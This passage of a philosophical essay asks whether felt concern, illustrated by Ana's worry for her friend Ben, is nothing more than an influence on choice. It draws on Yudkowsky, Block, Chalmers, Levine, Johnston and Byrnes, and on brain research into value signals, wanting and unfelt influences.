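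### Bleggs, rubes and a leftover question

This form of explanation goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asked why people argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. They may agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, and still feel that something is left to settle.

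His example is a factory where a worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark, and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. But about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium. Someone choosing a bin for one of these should treat it as a rube, because the factory wants the metal, but someone guessing whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. If the worker already knows the object's colour, shape, texture and metal, and whether it glows, she has nothing left to predict, but she may still wonder whether it is really a blegg.

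Yudkowsky explains this with two simple neural networks. In one, each feature connects directly to every other feature and helps predict it. Once the values of all five features are known, the network has no other units whose values could be in question. But it needs 10 connections for five features and 190 for twenty. In the other network, each feature connects only to a central unit that stands for "blegg or rube", so the network needs only one connection per feature. This design is faster and uses fewer resources, and Yudkowsky thinks it is closer to how the brain works. But its central unit doesn't correspond to any single feature of the object.

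Suppose blue, egg-shaped, furry and glowing each contribute 1 to the central unit's score, and palladium contributes −1. The odd egg scores 3, which is above zero, so the network classifies it as a blegg. If palladium contributed −5 instead, the score would be −1 and the network would classify the same egg as a rube. A person whose brain worked this way would not be aware of any weights. She would wonder whether the egg was a blegg, and would think she was wondering about the egg. Yudkowsky thinks this is the position of people who know Pluto's mass and orbit and still argue about whether it is a planet.

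This explains why someone is inclined to ask a question, but not why she has any subjective experience. "Feels" can refer to the inclination or the experience. "It feels as if there's a question left" may describe only a tendency to keep asking. We could build that tendency into a machine by connecting the central unit to a printer that types "But is it a blegg?" whenever the score is close to zero, but few people would think the machine felt puzzled.

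Yudkowsky can explain disputes about bleggs without assuming that running the right kind of algorithm is, or is enough for, having an experience, but explaining Ana's felt concern in the same way requires that assumption. He comes close to asserting it in *Dissolving the Question* when he writes that "the cognitive algorithms we use, are the way the world feels".

Yudkowsky also sets a standard for explanations of this kind. *Righting a Wrong Question* recommends asking "Why do I think I have free will?" instead of "Why do I have free will?", because the belief certainly exists and must have causes. According to *Dissolving the Question*, a good answer breaks the production of the belief into steps that are not themselves puzzling. Suggesting that ancestors who believed in free will were more optimistic and had more children is not enough, because it doesn't explain how a brain produces the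 belief. Pope and Turner's sentence does not meet this standard, because it mentions an influence and a feeling but gives no steps from one to the other.

### Three readings

One can read the sentence as an identity claim. On this reading, the concern Ana feels when she lies awake worrying about Ben is the friendship influence at work, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. Someone who defends this reading must show that the feeling occurs when, and only when, the influence is at work, and that a full description of the influence would leave out nothing about the feeling.

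The feeling may instead be a simplified picture that Ana's brain forms of its own influences, as a fuel gauge gives a simplified picture of what is in the tank. The picture could omit or exaggerate an influence, just as a gauge can stick, so on this reading the feeling may not match the influence. Defenders of this view must show that brains form such pictures, and explain why this one has the character of concern and why having it is, or seems to be, an experience.

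On the most cautious reading, the influence explains only why Ana says and believes that she cares. To establish this, researchers would have to trace her words and beliefs back to the influence, which is an ordinary but difficult task for cognitive science. They would learn nothing about experience from the result unless they also assumed that there is nothing to explain beyond what she says and believes, and with that assumption the reading would no longer be cautious.

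### The same function without the feeling

A well-known argument against functionalism applies directly to the identity claim:

1. If felt concern is nothing over and above a state with a certain functional role, then anything that has a state with that role feels concern.
2. Something could have a state with that role and feel no concern.
3. Therefore, felt concern is something over and above a state with that role.

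A philosopher can reject premise 1 by identifying felt concern with a particular kind of nerve activity, so that a system without nerves could have the role and lack the feeling. But anyone who says that caring is what an algorithm feels like can't give this reply, since the same algorithm can run on very different materials.

Ned Block supports premise 2 with a thought experiment known as *The China Brain*. He imagines that the Chinese government persuades the whole population to act out the workings of a human mind for an hour, with each person doing a small part and passing signals to others by radio. Suppose they act out Ana's mind on a night when Ben is in hospital. Their signals eventually make an artificial body pick up a telephone and ring the ward. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether the system as a whole has any conscious experience. He calls this the absent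 qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. The lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia* describe his objection as a charge of "liberalism", meaning that functionalism attributes mental states to things that don't have them.

Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people would be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate that an adequate model of the mind would need at least 10^30,000,000. Nobody can picture a crowd that large, so our intuitions about it may be worthless. But the number depends on how we divide the work. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so assigning one person to each neuron would take about eleven times Earth's present population. The doubt about whether the crowd would feel anything seems just as strong at that size.

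Sydney Shoemaker denies premise 2, and in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* he defends an argument that starts from self-knowledge. Suppose a state with no felt quality could play exactly the same role as Ana's worry, including making her believe that she feels worried. She would then have that belief whether or not she felt anything, so she couldn't know that she felt worried. But she does know, so a state without the feeling can't play the whole role. One can reply that the feeling may produce the belief in Ana even if something else might produce it in Block's nation, just as a genuine ticket gets someone past the inspector even if a forged one might too.

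David Chalmers gives a more extreme example for premise 2, a zombie that is an atom-for-atom duplicate of Ana but has no experience. He thinks we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and concludes that experience is a further fact about the world. But he doesn't think zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kinds of experience.

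Suppose surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her organization stays the same, so she keeps reporting a sharp worry about Ben. If chips can't support experience, her worry must either disappear at a single replacement or fade gradually while she insists it is as sharp as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible. If he is right, Block's nation would feel worried after all. This supports the claim that the right function always brings the feeling with it. It doesn't support the claim that the feeling is nothing more than the function, because Chalmers thinks a law of nature connects the two.

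David Lewis used functional analysis to argue for an identity in 1966. Applied to felt concern, his argument runs:

felt concern = the state that plays role R

the state that plays role R = neural state N

therefore, felt concern = neural state N

The first premise is supposed to follow from the meaning of "felt concern", and the second is supposed to come from neuroscience. Smart chose identity over mere correlation because it was simpler, but here the identity follows logically from the premises. A duplicate of Ana would be in state N and would therefore feel concern. On this view, people who think they can conceive of a zombie have overlooked what their words mean.

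The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute the first line. Álvarez-González and Roige (2026), in *Conceptual Foundations of Affective Polarization*, find two notions of affect in current research. Cognitive scientists define affect by its role, in which the brain appraises something as personally significant and the appraisal triggers bodily arousal, tendencies to act, and a positive or negative signal. Many philosophers define it by how it feels. Álvarez-González and Roige argue that one can't derive either notion from the other by reasoning alone. If they are right, the meaning of "felt concern" isn't enough to make Lewis's first line true, but we could still discover that it is true, as we discovered that water is H2O.

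### What an identity would explain

Joseph Levine's objection allows that the identity may be true. He starts from Saul Kripke's argument about two statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). Kripke held that such statements, if true, could not have been false, yet both seem as if they could have been. For heat, we can explain this impression away. When we think we are imagining heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining something else that produces sensations of heat. But we can't say that someone who imagines pain without C-fibres firing is imagining something that merely feels like pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Levine says in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that the usual distinction between how things appear and how they are does not seem to apply to conscious states.

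Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, draws the weaker conclusion that there is an explanatory gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts pain with heat. Once we know from physics how moving molecules do everything we associate with heat, there is nothing more to explain. When we are told that pain is a certain neural or functional state, we learn a good deal, but not why it feels the way it does.

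Suppose Ana's friendship influence bids 2.0 for visiting Ben one evening, and a craving bids 2.0 for a donut on another. Against the same alternatives, both have the same effect on her choice. Yet worrying about a friend feels different from wanting a donut, and the size of the bid doesn't explain why. A defender can reply that the two states also differ in their effects on her attention, memory and body. These differences might predict which feeling goes with which state, but we could still ask why a state with those effects should feel like dread, or why it should feel like anything.

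Those who reply that an identity needs no further explanation still have to say why identifying a feeling with a brain state seems to leave something out when identifying water with H2O does not. Many of them argue that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences. Ana can think about her worry by having it and attending to it. She can also think about it by reading a neurological description, but that doesn't make her worry. The two ways of thinking are so different that they seem to be about different things, even if both are about the same brain state.

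Álvarez-González and Roige point out that Chalmers also accepts that people think about their experiences in this special way, although he believes the experiences aren't physical. Accepting it therefore doesn't settle whether the identity holds. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, the gap by itself doesn't prove that feelings and brain states are distinct either, although Levine's later work has moved towards the view that experience is basic and emerges from physical systems. The phrase "what it feels like from the inside" therefore suggests more than an identity can give Pope and Turner. It may be true and important that felt concern is identical to the influence, but that doesn't explain why the influence feels like concern.

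### Is the feeling an illusion?

Keith Frankish thinks there is no feeling of the kind that Levine wants explained. On his view, illusionism, our brains represent our own states as having simple, private and indescribable qualities, but the states don't have them. Illusionists can accept that Ana worries about Ben and that this is bad for her, but they deny that her worry has a special quality beyond what it does and how her brain represents it.

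Daniel Dennett prepared the way for this view in *Quining Qualia* (1988). He argues that nothing has all the features that philosophers ascribe to qualia, the ways things seem to us, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. He imagines two coffee tasters who have both stopped enjoying their company's coffee. One says that it tastes the same but he no longer likes that taste. The other says that the taste has changed for him. Dennett doubts that either man could tell by introspection which had happened. Similarly, after twenty years of Ben's crises, Ana may not know whether her worry has become duller or she minds it less. A believer in qualia can reasonably blame her memory, since she may be misremembering her past worry rather than misjudging her present one.

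Illusionism fits well with the idea that felt concern is a simplified picture of an influence, and it makes Yudkowsky's example directly relevant to experience. On this view, asking "But how does it feel?" once we know every functional fact about Ana's concern would be like asking whether the egg was really a blegg. The analogy is weakest where it matters most, because the illusion in the factory is only a tendency to ask an empty question, while Ana's supposed illusion is that she feels dread. A traveller who sees a mirage is wrong about the lake but still has an experience as of a lake. Similarly, seeming to feel dread is already unpleasant.

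Illusionists reply that "seeming" here means only that her brain represents a feeling and produces the conviction that there is one. This position is consistent, but they still have to explain how the brain produces such a stubborn conviction. Frankish accepts that as the main task for his view, though nobody has yet given the kind of step-by-step account that Yudkowsky demands. Yudkowsky also says that no dissatisfaction remains when someone has really dissolved a question. Plenty of people who understand illusionism still think it leaves something out, so by his test the question about experience is still open.

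### Why this influence is felt and others are not

On her way to Ben's house, Ana keeps to the sunny side of the street, steps round a loose paving stone, and takes the left-hand path through the park because she took it yesterday. Each of these choices reflects an influence that depends on context and favours something, but she may feel nothing in particular about any of them. People may also evaluate some things without feeling anything. Álvarez-González and Roige mention a possible case of affect without felt experience, the decoy effect, in which adding a third, worse option changes how people value the first two.

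Ana feels the influence we call her friendship with Ben on some occasions and not on others. On the train she leaves him the window seat without thinking about it, and that night she lies awake worrying about him. If felt concern were simply this influence at work, she should also have felt something when she left him the seat. She may have felt it too faintly to notice or remember. But we would need independent evidence of such faint feelings, because without it we could say the same about the paving stone.

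A better answer is that people feel an influence only when its results are available throughout the mind, for memory, planning and speech. This resembles global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. It would explain why Ana can talk about her worry but hardly knows that she gave up the seat. But the brain also broadcasts information that a person need not care about, such as tomorrow's weather forecast or the colour of the curtains. The broadcast would then explain why Ana's state is conscious, and the influence would explain at most why it is about Ben and upsets her.

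These cases are easier to explain if the brain has a simplified picture of itself. Ana feels the influences that appear in that picture, which need not include the influence of every paving stone. She can also worry about Ben on a plane, because the picture can still represent him as important when there is no choice to influence.

### A tug in Ana or something about Ben

When Ana lies awake, she isn't usually aware of a force pushing her towards the telephone. She thinks of Ben alone on the ward, and it is Ben who seems to matter. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, treats this as a clue to what affect is. For him, being drawn to things or repelled by them is a way of perceiving them. It reveals the quite specific ways in which they are appealing or repellent, and someone who lacks the right affect is blind to these. He observes that detailed praise convinces us and formulaic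 praise doesn't, because we assume that only someone who is really taken with a person would notice the details. One can turn his view into an objection:

1. Felt concern presents Ben as mattering.
2. An influence on choice does not present anything as mattering.
3. Therefore, felt concern is not the same thing as an influence on choice.

In support of premise 2, Johnston adapts Quinn's radio example. He imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs counterclockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The urge might be very effective, but he would not understand why he was acting on it. Judging the activity good in some way would not be enough to give him that understanding, since he could force down his fifth protein bar of the day because he thinks the extra weight would give him gravitas, and still wonder why he was doing it. Adding pleasure or relief to the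 urge would not be enough either, because the result would be something like compulsive hand-washing, which still makes little sense to the person who does it. A higher-order desire isn't needed, since someone who is addicted to internet chess and wants to be rid of the desire still sees the appeal of chess, and so understands why he plays.

Johnston concludes that the urge lacks any experience of its object as worth pursuing. He compares the urge to clairvoyance. If detailed convictions about the next room simply popped into your head, you would ask yourself why you believed them, whereas you don't ask why you believe someone is next door when you hear people talking through the wall.

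A shard theorist can reply to premise 2 that Ana's influence isn't a blind push either, because it can be directed at Ben and not at a feeling of her own, just as the baby's juice shard is directed at juice and not at reward. But an influence can be directed at a thing without presenting it as mattering. The urge to turn doorknobs is directed at doorknobs, yet doorknobs don't seem to matter to the person who has the urge.

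Steve Byrnes accepts that concern presents Ben as mattering, but thinks the appearance is misleading. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he proposes that one part of the brain comes up with a thought and another part assigns it a number, which he calls its valence. By this he means a signal that guides thought and action, not how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. A person will probably keep a plan in mind and carry it out if its valence is positive, while a plan with negative valence gives way to another thought. Because people know the world only through their thoughts, the valence seems to belong to the things they are thinking about. If someone's brain gives a high valence to thoughts about the moon, the moon seems cool whenever they look at it or imagine it, so coolness seems to be a property of the moon. Byrnes calls this a kind of perceptual illusion, and borrows Yudkowsky's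 comparison with a tiny XML tag, a label in a computer file, hanging off the thing itself.

Byrnes suggests that the numbers for the parts of a thought combine roughly by addition. Suppose Ben contributes 3 and an ugly green hat contributes −1. The thought of the hat on a stranger then scores about −1, but the thought of it on Ben scores 2, and Ana finds it endearing. This is much closer to the step-by-step explanation Yudkowsky wants. It explains why Ana's concern seems to be about Ben and not about herself, but not why assigning a number to a thought should feel like anything.

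Johnston's doorknobs are also a problem for Byrnes. If people carry out plans because the thought of them has positive valence, and positive valence makes things seem good, then turning a doorknob should seem good to someone who keeps doing it. In Johnston's example, it doesn't. Byrnes could answer that tics and compulsions bypass the valence system, which researchers could investigate. But then some influences on choice would not make anything seem good or bad, so even on Byrnes's account, having an influence would not be enough for felt concern. He could also say that turning the knob does seem faintly good to the man as he does it, which would mean that what Johnston describes never quite happens.

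Johnston calls views like Byrnes's Projectivism, and one of his several arguments against them concerns disgust. A Projectivist may say that our ancestors avoided infection because carcasses revolted them, so evolution produced creatures that project disgust onto a neutral world. Johnston replies that evolution may equally have favoured creatures that could detect what really is disgusting, and that the Projectivist story has no more empirical content than this one. That seems right, but it doesn't favour the detection story either. The Projectivist can add that carcasses, germs and nervous systems are enough to explain the revulsion, so we need not suppose that disgustingness exists as well. Johnston answers that if we believed only in what the most basic explanations require, we would also have to give up our common life with other animals, which the evolutionary story itself presupposes.

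He also argues from disagreement. If hemlock tea gave only one person pleasant hallucinations, she would conclude that it was pleasantly hallucinogenic for her. But if she found a view beautiful and others didn't, she would think that she had made a mistake or that they were missing something, not that the view was "beautiful for her". This suggests that judgements of beauty are not reports of a tendency to produce agreeable states. But it shows only what people take themselves to be judging, and the illusion that Byrnes describes would make them judge this way. The argument also fits friendship less well than beauty. Ana can naturally say that Ben matters to her, and she doesn't think that strangers who don't lie awake worrying about him are missing something, though she would if they saw nothing bad in his being in pain.

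### Whether knowing the mechanism should weaken the caring

Suppose Ana comes to believe that her concern for Ben grew out of rewards for his smiles, and that his seeming to matter is her brain's way of representing a number. She might then reason as follows:

1. I care about Ben because he seems to me to matter.
2. Past rewards would have made him seem to matter whether or not he did.
3. If something would have seemed true whether or not it was, the fact that it seems true is no reason to believe it.
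4. Therefore, I have no reason to believe that Ben matters, and should care about him less.

Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks. Yudkowsky points out that a full causal explanation of his belief that he is wearing socks includes the socks, whereas a full explanation of a mirage includes no lake. Both beliefs have causes, but only the belief in the lake is explained away. Similarly, he says in *Thou Art Physics* that physics underlies and includes our decisions but does not explain them away. The history of Ana's concern includes Ben's jokes, his patience, and the night he sat up with her after her grandmother died. If facts like these are part of what makes him matter, then the explanation of her concern includes what she is concerned about, as with the socks. Premise 2 assumes that his mattering is separate from all such facts.

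Even if it is separate, and Ben's seeming to matter is more like the lake, it doesn't follow that Ana should care less about him. Byrnes compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long. On his account, both come from valence, which ultimately comes from innate drives. If there is no objective morality, that is no reason to sit down instead of seeking justice. Similarly, Ana's wish not to be fooled by her own brain has the same kind of origin as her concern for Ben. A discovery that applies equally to all her wants is no reason to give up that concern in favour of the others.

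A discovery about a particular concern, by contrast, can give someone good reason to reconsider it. If Ana found out that a rival firm had been paying Ben to befriend her, she would have good reason to reconsider, because the kindness she valued had been an act. She could still trust her other friendships. Johnston notes that everyday debunking works by this kind of contrast. In a Freudian story, a man decides that a woman is wonderful because this resolves a conflict between his attraction to her and a taboo against acting on it. The story casts doubt on her being wonderful but takes for granted that he found her attractive. We can't conclude from such cases that nothing has any real appeal.

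Johnston also worries about what Projectivism does to people who believe it. He retells a memory of the philosopher Martin Buber, who at eleven used to stroke a dapple-grey horse on his grandparents' estate. One day Buber noticed how much fun the stroking was and became conscious of his own hand. The next day the horse did not raise its head to him, and he felt judged. Johnston says that for a moment the boy had been taken with the fun of stroking the horse and not with the horse. He thinks Projectivism encourages us to treat everyone this way, and says that if the view is true, it is a disaster.

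Even if believing Projectivism can be harmful, that is not evidence against it, because a harmful belief can be true. The belief also doesn't have to cause harm. If the influence on Ana's choices is directed at Ben, learning how it works gives her no reason to start pursuing her own pleasure instead. She may still care less if she spends his visits thinking about her reward circuits, because she won't be paying attention to him.

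Johnston distinguishes urges from affective desires. He could restate his urge to turn doorknobs as an urge to turn them for as long as he has the urge, without losing anything. He could not do the same with his revulsion at injuring people, because it also makes him want to keep the revulsion if it begins to fade. Similarly, Ana wants Ben to recover even if she stops caring whether he does. This suggests that if thinking about the mechanism makes her care less, her concern gives her a reason to stop thinking about it during his visits and to listen to him.

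## What brain research shows about choosing and feeling

Byrnes's explanation of why Ben seems to matter assumes that Ana's brain assigns a number to the thought of him. Neuroscientists have looked for such numbers since the late 1990s, often in monkeys choosing between fruit juices. If such a number exists, "how much Ana values the friendship" might refer to a quantity in her brain. Other experimenters have tried to separate what moves an animal or person to act from what they feel. Their results bear on whether felt concern could simply be an influence on choice.

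### Juice and the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, in monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. The experimenters can work out an exchange rate between the juices from a monkey's choices. If a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and is undecided between one drop of grape and three of apple, then a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to this monkey. Every offer can then be put on one scale, where two drops of grape are worth 6 and five drops of apple are worth 5.

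Researchers then look for neurons whose firing follows these figures. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) describe three groups of cells that they found in mice and that earlier studies had found in monkeys. One group tracks the value of a particular offer, another tracks which offer the animal takes, and the third tracks the value of whatever it takes. With the figures above, a cell in the third group would fire at about the same rate when the monkey took one drop of grape juice as when it took three of apple. In the monkeys, the cells' firing did not depend on which juice was on the left and which was on the right, so the cells were not just preparing a movement. In people, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in the same region and its neighbours rises and falls with the value of things as different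 as money, smells and attractive faces.

All these values are inferred from choices or ratings. The same method would assign a high value to a drug that an unwilling addict always takes, and to turning on a silent radio for Quinn's man. The recordings therefore can't show that an influence on choice is enough for valuing. They bear on the more basic assumption that an animal's choices have an inner cause whose strength varies with how much the animal prefers the thing, which revealed preference theory did not assume.

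### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally contain values, meaning single numbers for what things are worth, on a scale that covers food, rest and money alike and does not depend on what else is on offer. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they have to, but think most choices don't need them. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first, and compare neighbourhoods only if the rents are close. Rules of thumb like this predict many known oddities of human choice. Some predict circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no fixed set of numbers could produce.

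They also think the neural evidence is weaker than it looks. In an early study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such a signal seems to be the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. Anything an animal values highly will also attract its attention and make it move faster, so a neuron may be tracking attention or speed instead of value. When an experiment uses only three or four rewards, some neurons that merely distinguish between the rewards will by chance fire most for the best one and least for the worst.

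Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains learn directly what to do. If four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a learning rule can strengthen any action that turns out better than expected and weaken any that turns out worse, without recording how much juice each lever gives. The weights may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always presses the third lever, which gets it the most juice possible. The fourth lever gives just as much juice, but it has the same weight as the first, which gives the least.

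This is close to Pope and Turner's view that reward strengthens computations without anything needing to represent reward. It is also a problem for anyone who measures how much a person values something by how strongly it influences their choices. Suppose Ana has two friends whose company is equally good for her, but because of early luck, only one of them influences her choices. Judging by those choices, the other friend means no more to her than a stranger. That might be true, but her choices might also reflect an accident of how she learned.

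An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv discuss, suggests that people do sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. If, for example, the first pair won a pound 75% and 25% of the time, and the second pair lost a pound 75% and 25% of the time, the worse option in the first pair would be worth 25p on average and the better option in the second would be worth minus 25p. When the experimenters offered these two together, people tended to choose the one from the losing pair. They had learned to pick that option in its own pair and to avoid the other option in the winning pair, and they carried these habits over.

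Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons encode value on a common scale. If neurons do, their response to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers of juice should match their response to a single 0.2 ml offer. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this test.

### Replies and newer recordings

Defenders of value signals reply that interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex changes choices, which a mere correlation with value would not explain. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews this evidence. Electrically stimulating the central part of the region while a monkey considers one option makes it more likely to pick the other, as though it had lost track of what the first was worth. When Kuwabara and colleagues switched off the lateral part in mice, the rates at which the mice traded one juice for another changed erratically. But *Medial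 orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the medial part in rats did not affect their choices. These two results need not conflict, since they concern different parts of the region and different species.

Monkeys with damage to the region are still as good as healthy monkeys at learning which objects come with food. But when healthy monkeys have eaten their fill of their favourite food, they switch to objects that come with another food, while monkeys with damage to the central part of the region keep choosing objects that come with the favourite. Some researchers conclude that the region mainly holds a map of the current situation, in which value is one entry among several. Padoa-Schioppa replies that values used in choosing and values used in learning are, in principle, unrelated. This reply is fair, but it limits what the signals could be.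 Ana acquired her attachment to Ben over years, so on this view it would be stored outside the region and only consulted when she chooses.

Work published in 2026 has strengthened the case for value signals in some respects. According to *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, pass a formal test from economics. If a monkey prefers A to B and B to C, there should be some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B, and the neurons respond equally to B and to that gamble. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, address the objection that neurons seldom track just one thing. They reanalysed their mouse recordings without assuming that each cell does, and still found the layered circuit they had described earlier.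 *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 artificial networks, trained separately on choice tasks, which all developed units for offer value, chosen value and choice. This makes such signals a natural solution to the problem, though brains may use a different one.

The most direct challenge comes from Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in how likely they were to arrive. A separate bar on a screen showed each attribute, and the bar's colour determined whether taller meant more or less. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars or the two probability bars used opposite codes, even if one drink was better in both respects. They made no more mistakes when the codes differed only between the sweetness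 and probability of the same drink. This is what one would expect if they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, without first adding up a total for each drink.

The neurons fitted this pattern. Of 322 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, about 10% at any moment tracked both attributes of the chosen drink together, and almost none did so for the rejected drink. Between 20% and 30% tracked just one attribute. When a monkey looked at a sweetness bar, cells responded to how much sweeter that drink was than the other. The display may have encouraged this by presenting the attributes as separate objects, which a monkey choosing between plain grape and apple juice would not see. Brains may well compare total values in some choices and individual attributes in others.

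If Ana chooses between an evening with Ben and a concert by comparing their cost and company separately, there may be no number in her head for what Ben is worth to her. That would be a problem for the simple form of Byrnes's account, but it would not refute the influence view, which requires an influence on her choices but no such number. "How much she values him" would then be a summary of many comparisons rather than a single quantity.

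### Rats drawn to a source of pain

Much of the animal evidence on whether influence on choice can be separated from feeling comes from Kent Berridge's laboratory. Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it, from "liking", the pleasure the animal gets from it. In rats, researchers measure liking by facial reactions, such as licking the lips when sugar touches the tongue. Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas would not feed themselves but still licked their lips at sugar. Dopamine is a chemical messenger once widely thought to produce pleasure. So an animal can apparently like something without wanting it.

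Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) studied the opposite case in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They made neurons in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light and placed each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave electric shocks. A laser stimulated the neurons whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice, then kept away from it and often kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats sniffed the rod and often chewed it, taking an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third.

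These rats were doing more than repeating a reflex. When experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times each in a 15-minute session. Rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. They ignored a wooden block and a dummy rod that gave no shocks, so the laser was not making them chew whatever was nearby. In a separate experiment, rats chose between sugar and cocaine. When the laser came on with one of the two, rats chose that one 87% of the time by the fourth day, whether that was sugar or cocaine. Control rats chose the two about equally.

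Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, narrowed the effect to neurons with one type of dopamine receptor. Rats took about 14 shocks a day when a laser stimulated these neurons and about two when the laser stayed off. Control rats took fewer than two.

Pleasure from the laser alone does not seem to explain why the rats put up with the shocks. Some rats would not work for the laser when it came without a rod, yet they still took about 14 shocks a day, compared with about 17 for the rats that did work for it. Only four rats in this comparison refused the laser, but the same thing happened in another group, where stimulation was less selective and seven refused.

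It is harder to be sure that the shocks hurt. Warlow and colleagues point out that the stimulated rats startled and pulled away at each shock just as the controls did. But a withdrawal reflex is weak evidence of felt pain, because a person may pull a hand off a stove before feeling anything. The stimulated rats also did hardly any burying, so their response to the threat had changed in some way. The experiments show most clearly that an attraction can be strong, flexible and aimed at a particular object when nothing about the object seems to reward it.

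These experiments bear on the premise that an influence on choice is enough for valuing. The rats' attraction depends on context, favours the rod, and leads them to find a way round an obstacle, so it passes several of the tests that exclude tiredness and habit. If it is not valuing, something else must be missing, and the experiments make pleasure one candidate. But concern can be felt without pleasure. Ana gets no pleasure from lying awake worrying, and a rat might feel something like a craving for the rod. The results show that something can influence choice without being enjoyed, but they leave open whether wanting has a feeling of its own.

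The rats treat the rod as something good to eat, whereas Quinn's man sees nothing attractive about a radio being on. If the rod appears attractive to the rats, a thing can seem worth pursuing without being pleasant to pursue. Byrnes would expect this if the number attached to a thought guides action and pleasure is separate.

### Unseen faces and unseen coins

People can report what they feel, so experiments on them can test directly whether an influence on choice has to be felt. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, flashed happy or angry faces at participants too briefly for them to notice. A neutral face immediately replaced each one, and participants had to say whether the neutral face was a man's or a woman's. Afterwards they had a drink. Very thirsty participants drank more after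 happy faces than after angry ones, but rated their mood the same.

*Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* treats the test of whether participants really could not see the faces as critical to the result, but the effect may not depend much on whether they could. In the follow-up experiments of *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, emotional faces again shifted how much people consumed, and the effect did not differ significantly when the faces appeared too briefly to see. Emotional words tended to have the opposite effect, which would not be expected if anything pleasant made people drink more.

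A mood rating could also miss a feeling that was brief or that was about the drink. Since the faces affected mainly thirsty people, they may have worked by strengthening a desire that was already there. Suppose, for illustration, that a happy face multiplies every bid for the drink by 1.2. A thirsty person's bid of 2.0 rises to 2.4, while a bid of zero stays at zero. A multiplier of this kind is no more a value than tiredness is, so a defender of the influence view could say that no value was influencing people without their feeling it.

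Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues avoided this problem in 2007 by using something people do want. Before each squeeze of a handgrip, participants saw a picture of a pound or a penny, and the harder they squeezed, the more of that sum they won. Some pictures appeared so briefly that people could not report which coin it was, but they still squeezed harder for the pound. Their lasting preference for more money affected their effort even when they did not know how much was at stake. The hidden pound may still have made them feel slightly keener without their knowing why.

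Each experiment is stronger where the other has a gap, and together they make it quite likely that something can influence a choice without being felt. They are better evidence than Ana's unthinking gift of the window seat that felt concern is not simply an influence on choice. But they also fit the more modest claim that people feel only some of the influences on their choices.

Feelings may still influence choice. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, distinguish three ways a face can lead to an action, through an inference, a conscious feeling or an unconscious reaction. A host's smile may make a guest try an odd drink because she reads it as encouragement, because it cheers her up, or because it sets off a reaction she never notices. As evidence for the route through feeling, they cite an experiment in which people who had been made angry received an unfair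 offer of $1 out of $10. Fewer refused it if the experimenters had warned them that their anger came from an earlier task. This suggests that people use their anger as information about the offer, and stop doing so when they learn that the anger has another source. The experiment doesn't show whether the felt quality of the anger or the brain state that produced it affected the choice, so it leaves open the old question of what a feeling adds to its role.

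### Pain that people do not mind

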